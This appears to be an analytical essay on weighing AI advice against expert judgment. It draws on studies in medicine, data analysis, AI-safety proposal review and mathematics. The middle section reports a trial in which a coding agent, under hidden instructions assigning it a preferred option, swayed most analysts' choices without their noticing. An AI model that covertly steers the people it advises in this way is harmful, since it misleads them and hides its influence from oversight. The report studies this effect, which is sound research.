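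Links to sources might give readers something to test where the argument itself does not. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied this with general knowledge questions. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. People do not seem to prefer either sources or explanations. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI fact-checking, participants found explanations helpful too, particularly when the AI was right or highly confident. Their finding explanations helpful when the AI was highly confident is less reassuring, because a model can be highly confident and wrong.

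### Laypeople and family doctors

Specialists may need an explanation less because they bring their own knowledge to it. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, some students said they knew the answer to a problem at once. They correctly judged whether R1's answer was right 80.0% of the time when they saw only the answer, but 61.5% of the time when they saw arguments for and against it. Showing both sides was the worst format for these students, although it was the best overall. These subgroups must be small, because the researchers chose problems that few participants could solve.

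*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared laypeople with doctors. Nature Medicine published the study under a new title in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department.

In the lay experiment, 623 people judged whether each of twelve photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An image classifier had diagnosed ten of them correctly. Some participants saw only its diagnosis and confidence. Others also saw an explanation from GPT-4V, a separate model that generated a justification for whichever diagnosis it received.

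With the explanation, people's accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the diagnosis was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. With the diagnosis alone, it rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. The explanation therefore raised accuracy by a further 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 when it was wrong. The rises and falls are measured from different starting levels, so dividing one by the other does not give a likelihood ratio.

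The explanation was a net benefit in this experiment because the AI was right five times out of six. If the benefit when the AI is right and the harm when it is wrong stayed as large as they were here, the explanation would do more harm than good with any AI that was right less than about 58% of the time. An AI that is right 90% of the time overall may still fall below that threshold when it contradicts the experts.

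When the classifier mistook a mole for melanoma, GPT-4V gave the misleading explanation that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and participants had read about it in a tutorial minutes earlier, so the explanation probably sounded like a correct application of the tutorial. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

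The doctors seemed to do much better. Xu and colleagues showed 153 primary care physicians photographs of a wide range of skin diseases and asked them to type in a diagnosis. Wrong advice from the AI hardly changed their accuracy, whether or not it came with an explanation. Zewe describes this as clinicians catching the AI's errors.

The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the task was hard. Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so accuracy could have fallen by only about 11 points even if every doctor had accepted every wrong diagnosis from the AI. If a doctor replaces her own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI, the AI has misled her, but her accuracy is unchanged.

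Xu and colleagues' second measure has the same problem. They call a participant deferential if she was right only on cases that the AI also got right. A doctor who ignored the AI completely would count as deferential if she happened not to recognise the two or three diseases it missed.

A comparison with 320 medical students is more useful because they did the same task. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. Experience therefore seems to have made the doctors more reluctant to follow the AI in general. That would protect them from its mistakes, but it doesn't mean they could tell when it was wrong.

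Adding GPT-4V's explanation to the AI's diagnosis did little for the doctors' accuracy, which rose by 25.8 points with the diagnosis alone and by 17.7 with the explanation, a difference that could be chance. The explanations did seem to improve the doctors' sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with the explanations, and the benefit held even when the AI was wrong. This could help members of a panel decide which of their own opinions to check.

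### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists, with nearly 14 years of experience on average, to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and a scan. One group had no AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons, or a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short comment on each.

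Step-by-step reasons came out best. Radiologists who read them were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists to recognise and correct the model's mistakes. The rates at which the radiologists agreed with GPT-4 give that conclusion little support:

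| Format of the advice | Agreed with a right diagnosis | Agreed with a wrong diagnosis | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 90.1% | 30.6% | 2.9 |
| Step-by-step reasons | 90.8% | 30.4% | 3.0 |
| List of five (agreement with the top one) | 87.7% | 80.0% | 1.1 |

These figures cover cases in which the diagnosis and its explanation were both right or both wrong. The reasons barely changed the ratio. Part of the gain in accuracy must have come from GPT-4 itself, which got 80% of the cases right when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. The reasons had no significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. A regression that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured them, so they may have helped a little.

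The radiologists also agreed with correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the step-by-step reasons contained errors. Either they did not notice the errors, or they recognised the disease themselves and did not need the reasons.

The second possibility also means that ratios near 3 are too high, because prior knowledge inflates them, as it did in the quiz with Claude. Radiologists without AI got 77.6% correct on the cases where all the formats were consistently right or wrong.

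The list of five diagnoses did badly, which is surprising because doctors are trained to consider alternatives and the list seems to do that for them. In a published example, about a woman with a mass behind her eye, the list put metastatic cancer first and gave reasons why the other four diagnoses were less likely, but no reasons against metastatic cancer. Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanation, by contrast, included a case against the AI's own answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five may also look complete, so that radiologists stop thinking of other diagnoses.

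The comparison is not quite fair to the list, because its top diagnosis was wrong in seven cases and the step-by-step format's was wrong in four. Some of those wrong diagnoses may just have been more tempting. But if the AI's screening report has a section on "alternatives considered", the panel should check whether it contains any real argument for keeping the programme.

Narrower expertise made little difference to these results. When radiologists worked on cases from their own subspecialty, those given step-by-step reasons were about 13 points more accurate than those without AI, similar to the gain for all participants. But this compares only accuracy, so subspecialists could still be better than generalists at rejecting a wrong diagnosis.

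### When a specialist and the AI disagree

Most of these experiments combine cases where the AI agreed with what people already thought and cases where it contradicted them. Only the contradictions resemble the panel's problem. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) counted the two kinds of cases separately in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

In one study, 46 doctors who worked in dermatology each answered 16 exam questions. After each question, they saw an AI's answer with passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

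In 219 of the 736 decisions, either the doctor or the AI was right at first and the other was wrong:

| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 219 disagreements | 110 of 171 | 17 of 48 | 1.8 |
| At least one passage seemed to support the AI | 93 of 121 | 15 of 23 | 1.2 |
| No passage seemed to support it | 17 of 50 | 2 of 25 | 4.3 |

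The ratio of 1.8 is the closest figure in this literature to the one the panel wants. If the panel's reactions were equally reliable and it found the AI's case convincing, it should raise its estimate from 20% to 31%.

Citations made the doctors' decisions less informative. Once doctors thought a passage supported the AI, they usually switched to its answer, whether or not it was right. Seeing support was some evidence that the AI was right, since doctors saw it in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 48% of those where it was wrong, a ratio of about 1.5. But they seem to have treated it as much stronger evidence than that.

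Chanda and colleagues think some passages were on the right topic but lacked the fact that would settle the question. Those passages came from real guidelines and a real textbook, so checking that the references exist would not have exposed the problem. Their result is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' finding that sources protect people from wrong answers. The two studies differ in their readers and questions, and Chanda and colleagues had no group without citations. They also did not randomly assign supportive passages to answers, and only two doctors switched to a wrong answer that seemed unsupported, so the ratio of 4.3 in particular could be far off.

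The same figures show that the doctors would have done better by switching to the AI's answer every time they disagreed, even though they were specialists answering questions in their own field with the evidence in front of them. The AI was right in 171 of the 219 disagreements (78%), whereas the doctors' own choices were right in only 141. In the 92 cases where they declined to adopt the AI's answer, it was right 61 times.

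Whether to defer to the AI depends on how often it is right in disagreements, and the doctors had no record of that. They ended up with the right answer in about 64% of the disagreements in which the AI was right and about 65% of those in which their own first answer was right. If they kept judging each case by how convincing the AI seemed, they would be right about 64% of the time, however often the AI was right. Always switching to the AI's answer would do better if the AI was right in more than about 65% of disagreements, and never switching would do better if it was right in fewer than about 35%. Judging case by case was the best of the three policies only between those two thresholds.

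The panel's 20% is below that range. If the panel judged explanations as well as these doctors did, it would make fewer mistakes by always keeping its own view than by switching whenever it felt convinced. It doesn't have to ignore the AI, though, because 31% is high enough to justify looking further, but not to justify closing a programme.

### When expertise protects

Specialists resist wrong advice better when they have already formed their own answer. In Xu and colleagues' study, the share of primary care doctors who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis and explanation before making their own diagnosis. The measure of deference is imperfect, but the order was random, so differences in the doctors' skill are unlikely to explain the gap. Columbia DBMI stresses this effect of order as the weak point in the doctors' resistance.

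Seeing the AI first also made both the doctors and the laypeople more accurate in their first judgments, because the AI was usually right. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved doctors' accuracy and late ones hardly did. The best order therefore depends on how often the AI is right when it and the person disagree.

Confidence has a similar effect. In Cohen and colleagues' first puzzle experiment, when the AI contradicted students, those least confident in their own answer switched 81.8% of the time and those most confident switched 35.9% of the time. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for whether the AI and the student were right. Confident people are harder to mislead and harder to correct, and a panel that has defended one guideline for years is probably very confident.

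Knowing about AI's weaknesses is a poor substitute for knowing the subject, because a doctor who has learned that models make mistakes still has to spot the mistake in a particular case. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which flawed suggestions from a language model made doctors less accurate even though they had been trained to use AI. They also cite a study in which heat maps made radiologists quicker to accept an AI's diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong.

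A reader who is an expert on one part of a report can still be misled by the others. Some of the panel's oncologists may read the statistical parts much as the laypeople read GPT-4V's remarks about moles. The ministry officials who asked for the report are in the laypeople's position for all five pages, and they will probably read it before they hear from the panel.

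## Judgment calls where no answer key exists

When researchers know which diagnoses were right, they can count how often doctors relied on an AI too much, by accepting a wrong diagnosis, or too little, by rejecting a right one. Part of the screening dispute has no answer key, so these mistakes can't be counted there. Suppose competent specialists can defend a limit of either 50 or 200 false alarms for each death prevented. If the panel moves from one limit to the other after reading the AI's five pages, nobody can show whether the change was a mistake or a correction.

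Without an answer key, overreliance and the likelihood ratio of the panel's acceptance are both undefined, because both require sorting the AI's recommendations into right and wrong. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) points out that the standard research on reliance assumes one exists. The rate at which people agree with an AI is a poor substitute for these measures, because a panel that accepts nine recommendations out of ten may be deferring to the AI or may have held the same views all along.

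Researchers can still measure influence. If they choose the AI's recommendation at random and keep everything else the same, any systematic difference in people's choices comes from the recommendation. They can also record whether people abandon a position they had already taken, whether their final advice fits their own figures, and whether their account of the decision mentions the AI. These measurements show how far the decision was the expert's own, which matters to a ministry that appointed a panel for its judgment. They can't show whether the influence did any good.

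### Fifty analysts and a coin

People usually assume that experts still make the important decisions when they hand work to an AI agent, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Herdağdelen and colleagues tested this assumption with 50 people who practise causal inference, which means estimating from data what effect something had. Each spent about an hour analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

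The cooperative subsidised an advisory service that farms could choose to join. Its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it, and considered it worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. Participants had to make five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with their options:

| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
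|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| Method of comparison | Compare farms' levels of productivity, with adjustments | Compare how productivity changed over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Farms the estimate covers | All members | Only those that enrolled |
| Weighting | By how much each farm produces | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | Discontinue it |

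A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. Hidden instructions gave the agent its side and told it to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that side, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. None of the participants suspected that the agent's opinions had been assigned.

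On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time. A side picked by coin flip would have matched their choices about 50% of the time if it had no influence, so the agent's lean had a large effect. People were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (86% minus 14%).

If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, that difference means that in 72% of the decisions, the participant would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. In the other 28%, she would have made the same choice either way, and half of those choices (14% of all decisions) happened to match the agent's side. Adding the 72% and the 14% gives the 86%.

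In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, so many participants probably had no opinion for it to overturn. When participants had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. The switching rate was 53 percentage points lower when the agent agreed, which implies about 7%.

The 60% is more relevant to the screening panel than the 86%, because the panel's members had opinions long before they saw the AI's report. But it rests on much less evidence. Fifty people made 200 of these decisions, and participants took a side at the start in at most about 46 of them. The agent would have disagreed in roughly half of those. The participants had also held their opinions for only a few minutes, while some panel members have defended theirs for years.

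### From four choices to a recommendation

The coin had less direct effect on the recommendation itself. Participants were 17 points more likely to recommend an option if the agent favoured it. If the agent's preference had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. The team also tested whether the agent's preference led people to recommend a policy that their own estimate did not support. That effect was 23 points, and chance could explain it too (p = 0.11).

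Each person made only one recommendation, so the trial compared two groups of roughly 25, and the 17-point difference amounts to about four people. The trial could easily have missed a real effect of that size, so these results don't show that the recommendation was safe from influence.

The agent could also affect the recommendation through the earlier choices. In an analysis outside the registered plan, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from the four earlier coin flips. Always predicting the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

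In an invented example, the service raises yield per hectare by 5%, but farms that follow the advice also spend more, so yield relative to costs rises by only 2%. Only the first measure clears the board's threshold. An analyst who accepts the agent's suggestion about which measure to use has therefore largely settled the recommendation, even if she then makes that decision herself. The panel runs the same risk if it accepts the AI's choice of trials.

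The participants' deference on these choices mattered even though both options were defensible, because the options led to different recommendations. Some of the choices also involve value judgments. Weighting every farm equally gives a smallholder as much influence on the result as a large estate, and an analyst can justify either weighting in statistical language that hides the question of whose gains should count.

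### What the agent's preference was worth

A coin flip chose the agent's side, so the agent was equally likely to favour an option whether it was the better or the worse one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the agent's preference for difference-in-differences was by itself no evidence for that method. But the agent had instructions to give up its side if the data clearly contradicted it, so its persistence was slight evidence that the data did not clearly contradict it. This rules out very little when both options are defensible.

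The considerations the agent raised can still be useful. An agent arguing for difference-in-differences might point out that the farms that joined may always have been better run. Comparing changes over time removes that advantage if it would otherwise have stayed constant. This is true whichever way the coin landed, and an analyst who had not thought of it has learned something relevant.

If the coin had landed the other way, though, she might have heard that farms perhaps tended to join just after a bad year and would have recovered anyway, in which case the change over time makes the service look better than it is. Suppose each of these two points, taken alone, would justify odds of 3 to 1 for the method it supports. Two undecided analysts who each hear a different point end up 75% confident in different methods, while an analyst who hears both is still undecided. KIberblick reports that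 the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the option it did not favour.

The participants were not necessarily foolish. They believed they were hearing a capable system's opinion, which can be worth something. In normal use, no coin flip decides which side the agent takes. When the agent had no assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

This consistency shows that the model has stable preferences, but not that they are good. It also makes agreement between analysts who use the same model less informative. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that many teams using the same model could produce a false consensus. If ten review groups in ten countries ask one model which screening trials to count, their agreement may amount to little more than one opinion.

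*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gives some idea of where a model's leanings come from. Agents estimated the effect of an exposure on disease, and the researchers framed the task so that the result either fitted or contradicted prior expectations. With GLM-5.2, the framing changed how often the agent reached a given conclusion by 88 percentage points. The gap fell to 72 points when the request specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when it also identified the measurements taken after the exposure. Expectations seem to have mattered more when the request left more open.

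In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), by contrast, researchers gave two agents an anti-immigration opinion before the agents analysed immigration data, and the agents' average estimates hardly changed. The tasks differed, so the two results may be compatible. An agent could ignore an opinion it was given and still follow its own expectations about what the data should show.

The immigration experiment also included a comparison with human researchers, whose estimates from the same data did shift in the direction of their own attitudes. A panel without the AI would therefore still reflect the leanings of its twelve members, though these may at least differ from one another, and colleagues may already know about them.

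### Persuasion or less work

An analyst might follow the agent because its argument convinced her, or because following it was easier than working out an alternative. Herdağdelen and colleagues do not determine which reason applied, and they have evidence for both.

In 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. They seem to have gone along to save effort, although someone who finds the first argument conclusive has no reason to ask about alternatives. Participants who switched after taking a side seem more likely to have been persuaded, but someone with an hour's work to finish might also give in because arguing takes time.

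The reasons people gave afterwards don't show whether the agent persuaded them. When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's points, sometimes in nearly the same words. A persuaded person would do this, but so would someone who had gone along without much thought and needed something to write.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) gives some support to the effort explanation. Twenty professionals with different amounts of data-science experience used the same AI agent for a company's hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, even though this meant finishing less.

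In the coin-flip trial, experience, education and distrust of AI did not reliably protect people. Small samples may explain the difference between the two studies, but so may the kind of task. An expert who examines a solution can find an error if there is one, but the agent's suggestion to Herdağdelen and colleagues' participants contained no error to find. To resist it, they would have had to think of the other option themselves and care which one they used.

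Researchers could test whether the agent persuaded people or they went along to save effort by giving them a similar task a week later without the agent. Those it had persuaded should tend to make the same choices again, while those who had gone along to save effort should mostly return to their own habits. Researchers could also have the agent prepare both analyses in advance, so that disagreeing with it takes no extra work. If people still sided with it 86% of the time, saving effort would be a poor explanation.

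The distinction matters to the panel because the two problems have different remedies. A member convinced by a one-sided case needs to hear the other side, while one who is tired and has forty more pages to read before lunch may need extra time more than another argument.

### Reasons without a source

Only 15% of participants mentioned the agent in any of their answers, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

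The 15% is a little less damning than it sounds. An analyst who justifies a choice of method normally gives the arguments for it, and where she first heard them is irrelevant. The participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately.

But the omission matters to readers of the analysis, because they normally take a signature to mean that a qualified person considered the options. Turner worries that an analysis can look sound and contain no errors while depending on choices its author hardly thought about. He also doubts that asking people how much they relied on AI fully reveals its influence. A minister could read a dozen justifications in the panel's opinion, all in the members' own names, and be unable to tell that several began as sentences in the AI's report.

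### Fewer errors, and the limits of the trial

People who used the agent also made far fewer outright mistakes. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it.

The coin flips determined what the agent favoured, but all 50 participants in the trial had an agent, so the comparison with people who worked without one was not randomised. Those people may have differed in skill or motivation, which could account for some of the gap. Still, 55% against 6% is a large difference, and the agent's help with the code probably explains at least some of it.

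If the benefit is real, it makes the problem of influence harder to solve. An analyst who watches an agent write correct code for half an hour has good reason to trust its next piece of code. She may also trust its preference between two weightings, though its record on code is much weaker evidence there. Telling her to use the agent less would bring back some of the errors.

The trial was also limited to fifty people doing one task with artificial data. They knew the statistical methods but were new to farm policy, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering late left more room for early results to shape the plan, though it is hard to see how this could produce a 72-point effect.

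The agent also had instructions to promote one side, so an agent without them might press its preferences less. Because both options were always defensible, the trial can't show how often these analysts would have made a bad choice on the agent's advice.

### How far experts agree with one another

When no answer key exists, researchers often use expert opinion instead. How well this works depends on how often experts agree, which *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured for research proposals in AI safety. These proposals are a good example because experts must judge them long before any results are available, and some concern future AI systems that nobody can test yet.

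The team had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. To measure agreement, the team checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, who had not been part of her discussion.

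Before discussion, the preferences matched 53% of the time, little better than a coin flip. The published summary reports that, after discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgments the researchers held with strong confidence, but these were only 65 of the 353 comparisons. Across all the judgments, agreement with the other pair was 49% after discussion, slightly lower than before, even though talking may have brought the two colleagues in each pair closer to each other.

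Baig and colleagues then built a test for AI models from the clearest cases. They kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the first researcher's preference 77% of the time. A more conventional calculation gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

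The figures may be low partly because one model wrote all the proposals, and some may have been about equally good. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion. More time could have resolved the disagreements that arose because somebody had misread the text, but it might not have resolved those about whether a technique would work.

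AI models did worse than the researchers. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the chosen preference 60% of the time. The others were close to chance, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about ten points in either direction, so small differences between models mean little.

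A low score on this test means that a model disagrees with experts, and the test can't show who is right. The models used a different standard in one respect, giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although the scoring guide told them not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' agreement with the researchers rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs this affected. An AI that rejects a panel's view may likewise be answering the ministry's question very literally while the panel answers a broader one.

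### What an expert's approval is worth

Agreement between experts puts a rough limit on how much one expert's approval can show. Suppose that one of two proposals really is better, and that each expert picks it with probability r. If their mistakes are independent, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = r² + (1 − r)²

Agreement of 53% corresponds to an r of about 62%, and agreement of 77% to about 87%. The likelihood ratio of one expert's preference is r/(1 − r), or about 1.6 and 6.5 respectively. If the AI's proposal started with a 20% chance of being the better one, an expert's preference for it would raise that chance to 29% or 62%, respectively. These estimates are probably too high, because shared mistakes raise agreement without making anyone more accurate.

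They also assume that the expert judged for herself. Suppose instead that she is as open to influence as the analysts in the coin-flip trial, so that she adopts whatever the AI recommends 72% of the time and forms her own opinion the other 28%. Even if her own opinions are right 87% of the time, she will now approve the AI's recommendation 96% of the time when it is the better option and 76% of the time when it is the worse one. The ratio falls from 6.5 to about 1.3, and her approval raises a 20% probability only to 24%. This is only an illustration, since it combines figures from two unrelated tasks. But it suggests that an expert's approval loses most of its value as evidence if she gives it after hearing the AI's case and would have accepted a case for the other side just as readily.

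On a pure judgment call, r has no meaning, because neither option is better. An expert's approval then shows that a competent person can defend the recommendation, which is useful to know, but the same is true of the alternative. The number of experts who approve can show how common certain priorities are in the profession, if the experts state those priorities before they read the AI's argument. Suppose three of the panel's twelve members favoured ending the screening programme before they read the five pages, and nine favoured it afterwards. The first three give the ministry some evidence of how specialists weigh false alarms against deaths. The vote doesn't show whether the other six learned of a harm they had overlooked or followed the only argument they were given.

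## Explanations that can be checked without trusting their author

The ministry can't tell why those six members changed their minds, because it has only their word that the argument convinced them. But on some questions, a reader can test the claim herself or run a program that tests it, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the explanation. In 2026, AI systems contradicted expert opinion on several such questions, and specialists quickly accepted that the AI was right.

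### Three conjectures that AI refuted

A polynomial map uses polynomials to send each point in space to another point. The Jacobian conjecture was that any such map is reversible as a whole if it is reversible near every point, meaning that no two points close together land in the same place. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample he found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his social media post.

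The post's evidence was the map itself, which readers could check even though the post would not have been persuasive as an explanation. The map has three coordinates. The last is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, and the other two are longer expressions of the same kind. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) lists three points that the map sends to the same place: (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). Anyone can confirm that the map's last coordinate is zero at all three. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, it is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5. A longer calculation shows that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Because the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible near every point, but it can't be reversible as a whole, since it sends three points to the same place.

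*Jacobian conjecture solution*, from Quantum Calculus, repeats the check of the counterexample with a few lines of code. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms it with the proof-checking program Isabelle, in an entry dated the day of the announcement. Finding the counterexample was much harder than checking it. Tao counts 1,299 coefficients that all have to cancel, while three general polynomials of the same degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would probably have failed.

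It is less clear what experts had expected. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports asking Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample. The answer was fluent but wrong, presumably because the model's training data ended before one was discovered.

Opinion on the unit distance problem is much better documented. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for large n the number of pairs stays below n^1.01, or n raised to any other fixed power above 1. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n raised to a fixed power above 1.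 In a version that mathematicians simplified, the power exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess is enough to disprove the conjecture.

In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Noga Alon calls Erdős's view the common belief, and Thomas Bloom thinks most of the effort went into trying to prove it. W. T. Gowers writes that it had never occurred to him to look for a counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for one and failed.

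OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the number theory it used, and he was soon convinced. Victor Wang says the complete argument fits in a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. But Gowers says he lacks the background to assess the proof in detail. So even here, some experts accepted the result partly because they trusted others who had checked it.

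The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The goal is to determine whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition on a list is satisfied. Each condition gives a required value for three of the variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has that value. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm in which the exponent is roughly n × (log log n)/√(log n). That fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any fixed c above zero, the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough.

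The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident in a stronger version of the hypothesis, but that researchers were unlikely to disprove it soon. His co-blogger Bill Gasarch published two-year-old notes in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) on why people believed similar conjectures. Gasarch's reasons include his own opinion and the fact that many people had looked for faster algorithms without success, which he says is not mathematical evidence.

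Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it was safe to treat the hypothesis as false, although he had not verified the proof himself. By then OpenAI had published a version of its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic had released its own refutation, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs.

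In all three cases, the AI produced something that the conjecture said could not exist. Such disagreements are unusually easy to settle because a single example is enough, although for 3-SAT, readers also had to check that the algorithm always works and is fast enough. The screening report claims that there is no benefit, which no single trial could establish.

These successes also don't show how often an AI is right when it contradicts experts. Melanie Matchett Wood, another contributor to the unit distance remarks, points out that the result leaves out all the times an AI wrongly claimed to have a proof. She expects that it will often be easier for an AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

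### When the experts' own answers were wrong

In physics, an AI's disagreement with experts has exposed mistakes in the experts' calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists. A world expert working without AI could solve a typical one in about a day or less. Each answer was hard to guess, and the researchers converted most formulas into numbers to compare answers automatically.

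OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of less than $3 each. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected solutions showed that Astra's answer was right in each of these cases.

When two separate derivations give the same hard-to-guess number, the match is strong evidence that both are right. But disagreement prompted the second look, so a mistake made by both Astra and a specialist could easily have gone unnoticed. Some specialists had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) similarly warns that agreement among its evaluators does not show how often they accept a wrong solution.

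Answer keys in physics seem to be wrong fairly often. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit in which experts reviewed six sets of test problems. Flaws in the tests, such as wrong reference solutions and ambiguous questions, accounted for 63% of the error cases they examined. So when a strong model contradicts a specialist on a well-defined calculation, the specialist has good reason to redo her own work.

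This applies less to broader disagreements. Chandra and colleagues note that physicists reach a calculation with a checkable answer only late in their research, after choosing a theory and a question to study with it. In their experience, the agents were much worse at those earlier choices.

### What each kind of check costs

Kinds of check differ in how much they depend on somebody's judgment. The scale below starts with those that depend on it least:

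| Kind of check | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Minutes to hours of computing, plus a specialist's time to read the formal statement | Whether the formal statement means what people think it means |
| Short calculation anyone can repeat | Minutes, with pen and paper or a few lines of code | Whether the inputs are right, and why the result holds |
| Independent derivation or replication | About a day for some physics calculations, many years for a screening trial | Mistakes and assumptions that both attempts share |
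| Source that a reader can look up | Minutes for each reference | What the author left out, and whether the source supports the inference |
| Overall weighing of considerations | Hours or days of expert time, with no clear point at which to stop | Whether the weights are right |

False claims rarely survive the checks near the top, so passing one should raise the odds that a claim is true far more than making a good impression does. The LSAT questions belong fairly near the top, although students still missed many of the AI's mistakes.

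How hard an explanation is to check can also depend on the author's help. Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, describes how his computer ran out of memory and he could confirm that the code compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores. A ministry could similarly ask an AI to supply its calculations as a spreadsheet or code. The panel would still have to check them, but it would not have to reconstruct them from five pages of prose.

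### Checking a proof and understanding it

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released an even longer proof, 17 million lines of Lean, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, a particular function equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points whose real part is exactly 1/2. Reading the proof at one line per second, without sleep, would take a person more than six months.

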